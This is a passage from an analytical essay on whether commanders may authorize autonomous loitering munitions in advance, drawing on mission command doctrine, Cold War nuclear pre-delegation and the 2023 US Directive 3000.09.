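The simplest objection is that endurance does not set the limits. A commander can launch a munition with nine hours of fuel into a box 10 kilometres on each side and let it attack for only 20 minutes. Bode and Watts themselves say that the Harop's operator chooses the area where it loiters. Article 36 also accepts that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a smaller area of land. If look-alikes were a hundred times rarer at sea, the expected number of false triggers in nine hours over 2,500 square kilometres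 would be 0.01.

Small boxes are harder to use at long range, however, because the target can move while the munition is in flight. A radar truck driving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 9 kilometres during an 18-minute flight, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 250 square kilometres around its last known position. After an hour's flight, the circle covers about 2,800 square kilometres. Roads and the time needed to pack up reduce these figures, but a commander who wants a good chance of finding the truck still has a reason to draw a larger box for a more distant target. A fresh sighting just before arrival would make the larger box unnecessary, but the munition needs a working link to receive it.

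Navigation error also makes small boxes harder to use. A drift of 1 kilometre an hour leaves no usable area in a 10-kilometre box after five hours, but still leaves about 1,000 square kilometres in a 50-kilometre box after nine. Keeping the box small on a long flight therefore requires a munition that can correct its position error under jamming. Otherwise the commander has to shorten the window or accept a larger box that is harder to vouch for.

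## Is mission command a precedent for delegating lethal decisions to a machine?

A commander who sends a munition on a long flight without a communications link cannot correct its orders on the way. Armies faced the same problem with people long before drones existed. Many adopted mission command, in which superiors state the purpose and subordinates choose the means. Some supporters of autonomous weapons treat this as a precedent, arguing that if a general may leave a decision to kill to a lieutenant he cannot reach, he may leave one to a machine.

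### What a mission order contains

After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, its reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Over the following decades this idea grew into *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". A commander gave subordinates a goal, the means to reach it and a time limit, and let them plan the rest. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought that no plan held with any certainty after the first clash with the enemy's main force, so he wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. The German army wrote the method into its regulations in 1888.

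The U.S. Army's doctrine, *Mission Command* (2019), traces its approach to these Prussians. A mission order gives a task (who does what, where and by when), its purpose, the constraints that keep units from getting in one another's way, and the result the commander wants. It leaves out how to do the task. The commander's intent is a statement of the purpose and the result, short enough that soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it.

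Under mission command, subordinates follow an order until it no longer fits the situation. They then have a duty to act on their own initiative within the commander's intent, even if they cannot reach the commander. In July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever German and Italian positions they found, cut communications lines and set up roadblocks, and the most alarmed German reports overestimated their numbers tenfold. The paratroopers could act usefully in places their orders did not cover because they knew the purpose of the landing. A munition blown that far off course would be outside its engagement box and could not attack.

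### The argument from precedent

The argument runs as follows:

1. Commanders already delegate lethal decisions to subordinates they cannot reach.
2. Shared intent, competence and accountability justify this.
3. A machine with encoded limits has an equivalent of each.
4. Authorizing a machine in advance is therefore the same kind of delegation.

Commanders do delegate such decisions, though sometimes less freely than the history suggests. In May 1940 the German advance through the Ardennes depended on exact march timetables. On the second day General von Kleist blamed delays on independent decisions by junior leaders and threatened offenders with the death penalty. Under American doctrine, commanders should also keep tighter control when units must synchronize closely, or when the legal and ethical position is unclear. Narrow, detailed orders are therefore part of the mission command tradition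 too, which helps the case for limits encoded in a machine.

However, the usual advice when commanders expect to lose contact has been to loosen orders. The US Army's field regulations of 1905 advised against detailed instructions when the situation might change before an order arrived, and told the writer to stress the objective and leave the means open. An advance authorization does the opposite, because the commander must settle every detail before launch. Distance then moves decisions up to whoever writes the munition's limits, rather than down to the person on the spot as it does under mission command. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* raises a related worry, that new technology may overcentralize command and end Auftragstaktik.

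The list of justifications also leaves out the doctrine's main reason for delegating, which is that the person on the spot often knows more than the commander. A munition over a square of farmland has a narrow version of this advantage because it can detect whether a radar is transmitting there now, which its commander doesn't know. But it can't detect anything that its sensors and software were not built for.

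### A bridge after a surrender

The claim that encoded limits are equivalent to shared intent fails when the purpose of an order disappears before anyone carries it out. Suppose a battalion commander orders a lieutenant to destroy a river bridge by six in the morning to stop an enemy brigade from escaping west. By four, her platoon has placed the charges and jamming has cut her radio. At five, the brigade surrenders. Through binoculars she sees its vehicles halted on the far bank, with white cloths on their gun barrels and their crews standing unarmed beside them.

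| Part of the order | What the lieutenant does with it | What a munition stores |
|---|---|---|
| Task: destroy the bridge by 06:00 | Prepares the charges | Coordinates and a time |
| Purpose: stop the retreat | Sees that there is no retreat left to stop | Nothing |
| Constraint: spare the village nearby | Keeps her fire away from it | Protected list |
| Desired result: brigade trapped, own army able to advance | Keeps the bridge for her own side | Nothing |

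A lieutenant who follows the doctrine does not blow up the bridge, even though nobody has cancelled the task. According to the Marine Corps Association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent*, a subordinate who realizes that the assigned mission will accomplish nothing goes back to the commander's intent. The lieutenant would probably leave the charges wired in case the surrender is a trick, and send a runner to report. She may be wrong, because if only one battalion has given up, the rest of the brigade could rush the bridge before she reacts. Armies that use mission command accept some errors of this kind in exchange for initiative.

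A missile programmed with the bridge's coordinates would destroy it at six without selecting a target. To make this a case of advance authorization, suppose the commander had instead sent a loitering munition to attack armoured vehicles within two kilometres of the bridge until six. At half past five it finds the parked column. The column passes every check in the authorization, so the munition, working as designed, attacks soldiers who have surrendered.

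Adding software that recognizes white flags would help here, but not if the brigade had agreed to a ceasefire by radio and shown no flags, or if friendly crews had taken over the vehicles. Each added rule covers one change that somebody foresaw.

A recall signal might be a better remedy, doing the job of a runner sent to a unit that is out of contact. Live video takes perhaps two million bits a second, while a recall could work with only twenty. The same transmitter could put 100,000 times as much energy into each bit, so a recall may get through jamming that blocks video. It would still fail if a hill stood in the way, and someone who knew of the surrender would have to send it in time. The designers would also need to stop the enemy from forging it.

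### Competence, refusal and punishment

The principle of competence applies to machines better than the principle of intent does. Engineers can run a seeker's software against thousands of recorded signals and measure its error rate, which nobody can do with a lieutenant. But that rate holds only for conditions like those in the test, whereas a lieutenant's training also helps her in situations her instructors never imagined. Her commander has seen her handle surprises in exercises, and the doctrine treats such shared experience as the basis of trust.

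Robert Bunker, a security scholar, objects in a 2020 paper on armed robots and mission command that military theorists wrote the doctrine for people alone. Machines have no morals, he writes in the paper, published by the Association of the United States Army, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". These qualities matter most when a soldier should refuse an order, such as one to fire on prisoners. A munition cannot refuse, and will attack anything that meets its conditions.

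An unlawful order to a platoon has to pass through a lieutenant and her soldiers, any of whom may object. A commander who uses munitions needs the cooperation of far fewer people. Soldiers have often obeyed unlawful orders, and a superior cannot pressure a munition into attacking a hospital on its protected list. But the staff who write the order may also write the list, and they can delete the hospital from it.

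The other difference is that threatening a munition with punishment does not change what it does, whereas Kleist's threat could change how his officers drove. The American Mind's essay on weapons control statuses argues that a machine "inherits the same accountability structure", because the commander who sets its status owns the consequences. That is correct about the commander, who under American doctrine can delegate authority but not responsibility, and remains accountable for what subordinates do. But subordinates are also accountable to the commander, so after a bad strike by a platoon, investigators can question both the commander and the lieutenant. After a bad strike by a munition, there is no lieutenant to question, although investigators may also look at the people who designed and tested it. The dispute over human judgment is partly about whether this leaves deaths for which nobody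 is properly responsible.

### Cherry and Johnson on command and control

Cherry and Johnson (2021), in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, come close to arguing from precedent. Both taught law at the US Naval War College, and Cherry had served in the American delegation to the UN talks. They compare a Marine platoon with a self-driving car. The platoon's commander explains the mission and its goals, and the Marines choose how to carry it out within the law, the rules of engagement and their standing orders. The car also chooses how to drive, within geographic restrictions and safety mechanisms. Cherry and Johnson conclude that the platoon, the car and autonomous weapons are all subject to command and control.

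They describe the car and the platoon as guided by "rules" or "intent", treating the two as interchangeable. The platoon has both, and the bridge example depends on the difference between them. They also quote a 2018 British doctrine publication that reserves the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The argument from precedent holds only for a machine of that sort, and the Harpy would not qualify.

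In their legal analysis, Cherry and Johnson stop treating the weapon as a subordinate. They hold that commanders, not weapons, bear legal duties, and that a weapon at most makes factual determinations, such as whether an object matches a target. Oktenli similarly distinguishes commanders' legal authority from the permission state of a weapon's software. On this view, the commander is using a weapon rather than delegating to a subordinate, so a precedent about subordinates is unnecessary.

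In the UN talks, the United States argues that what matters is whether machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders", according to *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021). This position is easy to misread for the same reason, since a machine can help carry out an intention without understanding it, as an alarm clock does when it wakes its owner on time.

Cherry and Johnson's main safeguard is the US targeting process. Before the commander decides, staff turn the commander's objectives into a list of targets, check that each is lawful, compare the available weapons and estimate the civilian harm from each. Rules of engagement can restrict a weapon's targets, range and time on station. Cherry and Johnson's strictest conclusion is that a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would achieve the same effects with less harm to civilians and without undue risk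 to friendly forces. A crew with a fiber-optic drone in range and a target already in view would often have such an alternative.

The process works less well for targets that turn up during an operation. Staff then have to find, identify and track the object, confirm that it is lawful, estimate the harm and get a commander's approval before the strike. A munition searching without a communications link meets only targets of this kind. Cherry and Johnson write that whether a system may perform these steps itself depends on whether its makers designed, tested and certified it to do so lawfully. The condition is sensible, but it leaves engineers to settle the central question of whether a machine can perform these steps lawfully.

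### A fire-control order instead

Defenders can compare an advance authorization to a fire-control order, such as the weapons control statuses that air defenders use, instead of comparing the machine to a lieutenant. In The American Mind's version of this argument, crews do not ask permission for every shot because the commander made the controlling judgment when he set the status. Crews don't need to work out the purpose of the operation to follow such an order, so a machine's inability to do so matters less. On this reading, the attack on the surrendered column was the commander's mistake, because he left the authorization window open until six.

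This comparison is better, but it concedes that the trust armies place in a lieutenant's judgment no longer supports the use of the munition. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that, among people, mission command becomes a rather empty concept if superiors delegate only execution, since even the Russian system decentralizes execution. The commander also has to answer for every change that might occur before the window closes.

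The fire-control comparison is also imperfect, because those orders go to people. A gun crew allowed to fire at anything hostile can still hold fire when an aircraft that meets the criteria behaves like an airliner in trouble. Defenders of the comparison therefore need to show that such discretion rarely matters for a given type of target. Their case is good for missiles closing on a warship, fair for air-defence radars, and poor for people, who can surrender.

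### Commander's intent for drones

In *Commander's Intent for Machines*, a Modern War Institute article, US Army intelligence officer Matthew Corbett (2025) proposes giving drones a version of commander's intent so that they stay useful when jammed. He selects one part of the doctrine, the "key tasks" that a force must perform to reach the desired result, because these are the easiest to convert into instructions for a machine.

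In his example, a ground unit launches small armed drones to look for enemy systems on a ranked list. Jamming soon isolates the drones from their operators. Each one switches to its stored tasks, flies to the suspected areas in turn and compares its camera images with the list. When it finds a match, it calculates the target's coordinates but does not attack. It flies back toward the place where it lost the link, and then toward its operator, until it can report the target to artillery or other weapons.

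Corbett's example is therefore a precedent for continuing a search without a link, while people still decide on the strike. Returning to regain the link delays that decision. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to go back ten kilometres, and in that time a truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers three kilometres. The method therefore suits dug-in guns better than mobile launchers. Corbett allows that a key task could be to destroy the target, and says that existing policy on human judgment would then apply.

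What he calls intent is also closer to a task list. In the doctrine, key tasks help subordinates stay focused on the desired result when the plan no longer fits. His drones carry out the tasks in sequence and would keep searching for guns even if the war had ended.

### Would AI that follows written intent help?

Corbett notes that language software can already extract tasks from written statements of intent, though researchers have rarely tried this with military orders. Armies could use such software before launch or on the munition. Before launch, a language model could read the order and draft the engagement box, target class and time window for staff to check. This might save time and catch contradictions, but the munition still could not respond to a surrender.

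A model on board could interpret the order in flight. If its order were to stop a retreat, it might see the white cloths and conclude that the retreat was over, as the lieutenant did. An article in War on the Rocks, a US security publication, expresses hope that within five years systems will go further and determine their own missions from the battlefield context, such as an unmanned submersible that notices an enemy ship and decides to shadow it. Such a machine would be much more like a subordinate, but it would also be much harder to check.

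Testers can check encoded limits at their edges, for instance one metre outside the box or one second after the window closes. An intent such as "stop the retreat" has no such precise limits, so it is unclear whether it covers ambulances or a ferry ten kilometres upstream. By the statisticians' "rule of three", testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000, and that result applies only to situations like those in the trials. Commanders write a new intent for each operation, and new wording could change the model's behaviour.

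Staff could ask the model to explain the order back to them. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant gave William Sherman the aim of a campaign and asked for his plan, and Sherman's reply six days later showed that he had understood. Grant also knew Sherman from two years of fighting alongside him. A model may restate an order correctly and still misapply it when the camera shows something unusual.

In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that the law of war requires commanders to reasonably foresee what their weapons will do, but doesn't require the weapons to have intent. Filler concludes that commanders may not use a system they cannot reliably understand in its setting. A munition that interprets orders more like a lieutenant could therefore be harder to use lawfully than one that only checks its limits.

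Designers could reduce this problem by letting the model withhold attacks but not initiate them. The munition would strike only if the encoded limits allowed it and the model also assessed that the attack's purpose still applied. Testers could check the limits as before, and most of the model's mistakes would result in missed targets. The munition at the bridge might spare the column. An enemy could exploit this by hanging white cloths on vehicles that were still fighting, although the law forbids pretending to surrender in order to attack. The munition could also show the restraint that mission command expects of a subordinate, but unlike the paratroopers in Sicily, it could not find something else worth doing once its orders no longer fit.

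## What does the pre-delegation of nuclear weapons in the Cold War show?

The munition at the bridge attacked the surrendered column because nobody could change its orders after launch. During the Cold War, American presidents wrote advance orders for the use of nuclear weapons in case they could not give the order themselves, and enough of the text is now public to show how they set the limits. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call this practice pre-delegation and compare it to the orders that told naval captains before radio what to do while out of contact.

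From the 1950s, Soviet bombers and later missiles could have destroyed Washington with little warning. The law passes a dead president's powers to the vice president, then to the speaker of the House and on down a list. One attack might have killed most of the people on that list, and few of them knew the war plans. If no survivor could give a valid order, the remaining weapons would be useless, and a Soviet leader who expected this would have less to fear from striking first.

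### What Eisenhower authorized

In April 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower allowed air-defence units to use nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States. He approved a wider authorization in May 1957, but it had no force until officials wrote detailed instructions and he accepted them. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he accepted them in late 1959. The instructions went to the heads of the Atlantic Command, the European Command and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers. Feaver and Geers write that up to seven commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

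The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces a heavily censored version of the order to the Strategic Air Command. The order allowed a commander to use nuclear weapons to defend the country or its forces, or to retaliate for a nuclear attack on it, when there was clearly no time for a decision by the president or a successor. He had to ensure that he did not assume this authority "through accident or misinformation", and the authority lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor. A February 1957 draft also limited the size and number of weapons to what was necessary and required an immediate report to the president (Wellerstein, 2020, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*).

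Eisenhower worried most about what would count as an attack. The draft defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat to the United States or its major forces. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that, at a meeting in December 1958, he asked what a commander would do if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. He also recalled the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident that should not grow into a major war. Officials replied that each commander's instructions would deal with such cases.

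James Lay's review for the White House, *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, had already found gaps in the draft. Under the draft, a single submarine trying to slip into a major port counted as an attack. Commanders could also assume that any unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, although Lay thought it might belong to a Middle Eastern country. The description of the target class fitted more than its writers meant, a weakness it shared with a radar munition's library entry.

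President Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in force, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Two years later Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should order a launch. In March 1964 he nevertheless recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions, which Johnson understood to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

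Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, summarized that version for Johnson in September 1964.

| Situation | Must the commander try to reach the president? | What he may attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | No, if the delay would make it impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | No, if the delay would make it impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
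| Nuclear attack on the US that has happened | Yes, by every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, by every effort consistent with preserving his command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

The commanders had the most freedom where they were least likely to kill civilians. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons against military forces alone was a much less serious matter. Feaver and Geers also find the case for pre-delegation stronger for defensive weapons, which have only a short time to work. But the air-defence weapons were spread widely. According to the National Security Archive, Christopher Bright's history of them raises the possibility that they were among the most dangerous in the arsenal, because someone could have used one inadvertently in a crisis.

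It is unclear how far down the chain of command the authority reached. Eisenhower did not want commanders to pass it on without his approval. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, reportedly did so because his headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of most days and ships farther west lost contact with Hawaii. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, claimed that some majors held the authority, according to NZPA's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*. The declassified texts do not confirm Ellsberg's claim, although Eisenhower's 1957 authorization allowed delegation down to commanders of field armies, fleets and air forces.

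### How the limits went out of date

By 1964 China and the Soviet Union had fallen out, and the main American war plan allowed a president to attack one and spare the other. Commanders with pre-delegated authority did not have that choice. Their instructions, by then code-named Furtherance, authorized retaliation against the "Sino-Soviet" bloc, which the Pentagon took to mean every country allied with Moscow or Beijing except Yugoslavia, according to the National Security Archive (2018). Bundy's summary for Johnson mentions only the Soviet Union, so the president may not have known how broad the instructions were.

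Johnson changed the instructions in October 1968. According to notes of a White House meeting cited in Burr (2012), *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, the earlier version called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor as national security adviser, told Johnson that the old version "was dangerous". A commander's authority lapsed when he regained contact, but the instructions had no expiry date to force a review.

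### The always/never dilemma

Political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the "always/never dilemma". Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when ordered and never to work otherwise, but most measures that help with one goal undermine the other. Pre-delegation allows retaliation even if the president is killed, but it gives more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake. Storing warheads apart from their missiles helps prevent accidental or unauthorized use, but an enemy may destroy the missiles before crews can attach the warheads.

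Suppose each of seven commanders has an even chance of surviving a surprise attack and a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly ordering a strike in a crisis. If only one of them holds the authority, retaliation is possible half the time and the risk of a wrongful order is 0.1 percent. If any of the seven may act alone, retaliation is possible 99 percent of the time, but the risk rises to 0.7 percent. If two must agree, retaliation is possible 94 percent of the time and the risk falls to about 0.002 percent.

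Requiring two commanders to agree would work only if two survivors could reach each other after an attack that had cut the lines to Washington. The calculation also assumes that the commanders' mistakes are independent, but one false radar warning could mislead all seven.

Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that elected civilians keep control. They think pre-delegation meets this demand better than the alternatives, because the president writes the conditions and can take control back once communications return. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that the useful question is when a state delegates, since officers must eventually be able to fire. He considers delegation early in a crisis especially risky, because uncertainty is greatest then and an enemy may read the preparations as a sign of attack. A commander who launches munitions under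 advance authorization usually delegates later, when the war is already under way.

### Coded locks and the officers who resisted them

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, so having the weapon is not enough to use it. In 1962, Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, partly because allied units had American warheads within reach and few Americans were guarding them.

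The locks conflict with pre-delegation. If headquarters keeps the codes, a commander who loses contact has permission to fire but cannot. If he holds the codes himself, the lock stops thieves and rogue crews but not him. Feaver and Geers conclude that a commander with this authority must be able to make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below him.

Parts of the force resisted the locks because a lost code could disable weapons when the country needed them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code to launch or enable a Minuteman. The US Navy, whose missile submarines were the hardest forces to reach, did not use locks that needed an outside code until the 1990s. British naval officers objected in the 1960s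 that locks would imply distrust of their captains.

The launching unit can change the limits stored in a loitering munition, since staff who can load a small engagement box can also load a large one. A higher headquarters could prevent this by signing the limits with a cryptographic key, so that the munition accepts no others. Unlike the code that unlocks a nuclear weapon, the signature would not need to be sent during the battle.

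### Britain, the Soviet Union and Cuba

On taking office, each British prime minister writes a letter by hand for each of the country's four missile submarines. The captain keeps it in a safe and may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The captain reportedly checks, among other things, whether the BBC is still broadcasting. Former officials and historians describe four possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgment, or place the submarine under an ally's command. The navy destroys the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so the public does not know what any of them contained. Unlike the American instructions, each letter therefore expires at the end of its author's term.

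The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Its central part is a set of rockets that fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles, so the orders can get through even if other communications are broken. According to former Soviet officers, leaders switch the system on in a crisis, and sensors then check for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions. If the sensors detect these and contact with the high command is lost, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker.

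Accounts differ on whether that crew really has a choice. The system's Western nickname, "Dead Hand", suggests a machine that retaliates by itself. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it, said its designers considered and rejected a fully automatic version. He also argued that Perimeter made war less likely, because a leader who was sure of retaliation did not have to fire at the first warning. A Russian general said in 2011 that the system was still in service, but no outsider has verified how it now works.

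Cuba shows how hard it is to establish what authority local commanders held. In 1962 Soviet forces there had roughly 100 short-range nuclear warheads, in addition to those for missiles that could reach the United States. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that the commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, could use the short-range weapons against an American invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. Historians have found an unsigned draft order to that effect. Moscow is documented to have ordered Pliyev on 22 and 27 October not to use nuclear weapons without its permission, though Khrushchev may have given him spoken permission earlier. The warheads probably had no coded locks to stop Pliyev's units from using them without authorization.

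The Soviet submarine B-59, near Cuba, also carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, while it was out of contact with Moscow, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force it to surface. One officer aboard said that the captain thought war had begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer, helped calm him. Other witnesses doubt the crew came that close to firing.

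### From nuclear commanders to munitions

The obvious difference from weapons without a communications link is that presidents delegated to people. Eisenhower wrote in November 1959 that the defence department should brief the commanders so that all were "of one mind" about the instructions, an approach close to mission command. But people can also ignore limits. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who then led the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that he would strike Soviet bombers if he saw them massing for an attack, which none of the known instructions allowed. A working munition will not exceed its limits, but it also could not have calmed the captain of B-59, as a person did.

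The difference in scale matters as much. One wrongful nuclear strike could have killed millions of people, and nobody could measure how often the system would fail. If an army launches 10,000 munitions and 1 percent hit the wrong target, investigators have 100 cases to learn from. But because each error does less harm, each authorization gets less attention. Eisenhower edited his instructions himself over several years, while a brigade's staff may write an engagement box in minutes.

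Commanders also had to verify that the condition for acting without a link had been met. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* shows that the Atlantic commander was to try every available means of communication, and could assume an attack on the United States only if all of them failed. Silence is stronger evidence of an attack when links rarely fail for other reasons. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is one in 1,000 a year. If the commander has only one cable and ordinary faults cut it once a year, a dead cable means an attack in about one case in 1,000. If he has many separate channels and ordinary faults silence all of them only once in 10,000 years, total silence means an attack in about 10 cases out of 11.

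A jammed munition has to verify its target, but it does not have to work out what the loss of contact means, because its commander expected to lose the link. Unlike the Atlantic commander, it has no second channel for checking whether the war is still going on.

Those who issue either kind of authorization have reasons to keep it secret. Feaver and Geers point out that publishing some of the rules helps deter an enemy, but publishing too many helps the enemy defeat them. A defender who knew a munition's target class could build better decoys. Secrecy also hid nuclear pre-delegation from the public. In September 1964 Johnson said in a speech that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy warned him that this was inaccurate and suggested a correction, which Johnson never made. According to Burr, even experts writing top-secret studies of communications failures could not discuss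 the instructions freely. Secrecy about a munition's limits would be less harmful if lawyers and neighbouring units could still read them.

Revocation is the part of nuclear pre-delegation that applies least well to weapons without a communications link. The Atlantic commander had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. From the late 1950s, the Strategic Air Command went further by having bombers that took off on a warning turn back at a set point unless they received an order to continue. A munition under advance authorization instead carries on without further orders until its time window closes. Ballistic missiles also cannot be recalled after launch, which is one reason nuclear planners put so much effort into the decision before launch.

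### Could a machine begin a war?

Donovan Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, distinguishes weapons that soldiers launch during a war from weapons that a state deploys in peacetime and leaves to decide when, where and against whom to fight. One example he mentions of the second kind is a system that decides when to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a sneak attack. His main case is a system that watches armed groups abroad, concludes that one is about to attack and strikes first, perhaps notifying the military too late for anyone to respond. He assumes the threat is real and the system spares civilians, but still asks who went to war.

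Under a long-standing principle of just war theory, only a proper authority, usually a legitimate state, may start a war. Phillips argues that a government that knows nothing of the decision has not made it, so the system violates the principle. One reply is that the state authorized the system to act in its name, and he notes that international law can hold states responsible for those they empower. He rejects this reply because some defenders of such weapons want them to enforce justice impartially, whatever the state's political will. He adds that the people in whose name a war is fought should be able to veto it, and they could not veto a machine that has already struck. He leaves open whether this is a reason to reject the weapons or to revise the principle.

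The rejection is too quick, since a state could authorize a system for its own defence without sharing that ambition. Eisenhower's commanders would have acted when he was dead or out of reach, but they would have been carrying out his decision about a situation he had described. They would also have been answering an attack, so the other side would have started the war. A machine given the same conditions would start one only if it mistook an accident or a fault for an attack, which is the error McNamara feared from people. The argument about a veto is stronger because it applies however accurate the machine is, and it depends on whether anyone can still reach the machine.

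A munition launched into an existing war does not normally raise Phillips's question, but it could restart a war. For example, a crew might launch one at noon with an attack window that ends at three. If the two governments agree to a ceasefire starting at one and the munition destroys a radar at two, the other side has no way to know that nobody chose to resume the fighting.

### What nuclear powers now promise

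In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia's doctrine reserves the decision for its president. According to Arceneaux, the release procedure also involves the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, but he expects Russia to loosen its controls early in a crisis.

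None of these commitments would rule out Eisenhower's instructions, under which a human commander decided. Whether the United States still has such instructions is not public. Blair's research indicated that they lasted until at least the late 1980s, and *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a 1998 Los Angeles Times article, cited unnamed sources who said some elements remained. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) reports a 2017 email in which US Strategic Command tied the authority to release nuclear weapons to the laws on who may exercise a president's powers, which is some evidence of reliance on succession rather than pre-delegation.

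North Korea, by contrast, adopted a law in 2022 that provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law does not specify whether officers or a machine would launch the strike.

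## What do governments now allow a commander to authorize in advance?

Governments publish more about conventional autonomous weapons than about their nuclear orders, and the United States has published more than most. Its main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. Both versions allow a commander to authorize a weapon to attack after it loses its link. The directive mainly governs which weapons the commander can have for that purpose, and the commander sets the size of the engagement box and the length of the time window.

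### What became of the rule on lost links

The 2012 version had a rule on lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms such as drones. Designers had to ensure that if the link degraded or failed, the weapon could select and attack only targets that an authorized operator had already chosen. A drone whose pilot had locked on to a tank could finish that attack, but it could not choose another tank to attack.

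In 2023 the Department of Defense dropped this rule. Jamming and degraded communications now appear only in the definition of "failure", which lists them as causes alongside coding errors and decoys. Designers must reduce to an acceptable level the chance that any failure leads to an unintended engagement. The definition adds that this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A weapon therefore does not have to hold its fire just because the link is down.

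The change has a limited effect. The 2012 rule stopped semi-autonomous drones, which were exempt from the strictest review, from becoming autonomous when an enemy jammed them. It never covered weapons that the Pentagon had approved as autonomous. The 2023 text does much the same, because it exempts a weapon from that review as semi-autonomous only if the weapon has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously. A drone that searches by itself after losing its link to the pilot therefore needs senior approval.

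The Pentagon dropped an unconditional rule that engineers could test by cutting a drone's communications link and watching whether it attacked a new target. Today, if a semi-autonomous drone accidentally attacks a new target after losing its link, that is a failure its designers should have made unlikely, but it does not violate a specific rule.

### Limits on time and area

The 2023 directive's main rule for the period after launch requires a weapon to complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get new input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only the timeframe. A munition without a link cannot get new input, so it must end the engagement. The directive does not specify whether the munition should then fly home, crash on empty ground or destroy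 itself. Deveraux reasonably infers from the text that it must return or self-destruct.

This rule requires the weapon to stay within the commander's intentions but does not limit what those intentions can be. A commander who means to search 2,500 square kilometres for nine hours complies if the munition stays inside that area and stops on time. In the earlier example, such a search had a 68 percent chance of ending in an attack on a wrong object if the area contained no radar. Pentagon reviewers must check that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", but they do this before the weapon enters service, without knowing which area a commander will choose.

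The directive also leaves "engagement" undefined. The rule covers the whole search if an engagement starts at launch, but only the last moments of the flight if it starts when the software picks a target. The broader reading makes more sense, since a limit on area would add little to a dive that lasts seconds, but the directive should define a term this important.

### Which weapons need senior approval

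An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check, among other things, the legal review, the test results and whether trained operators understand what the weapon will do.

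Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- autonomous weapons that operators supervise and that defend bases, crewed ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by equipment such as missiles
- supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers

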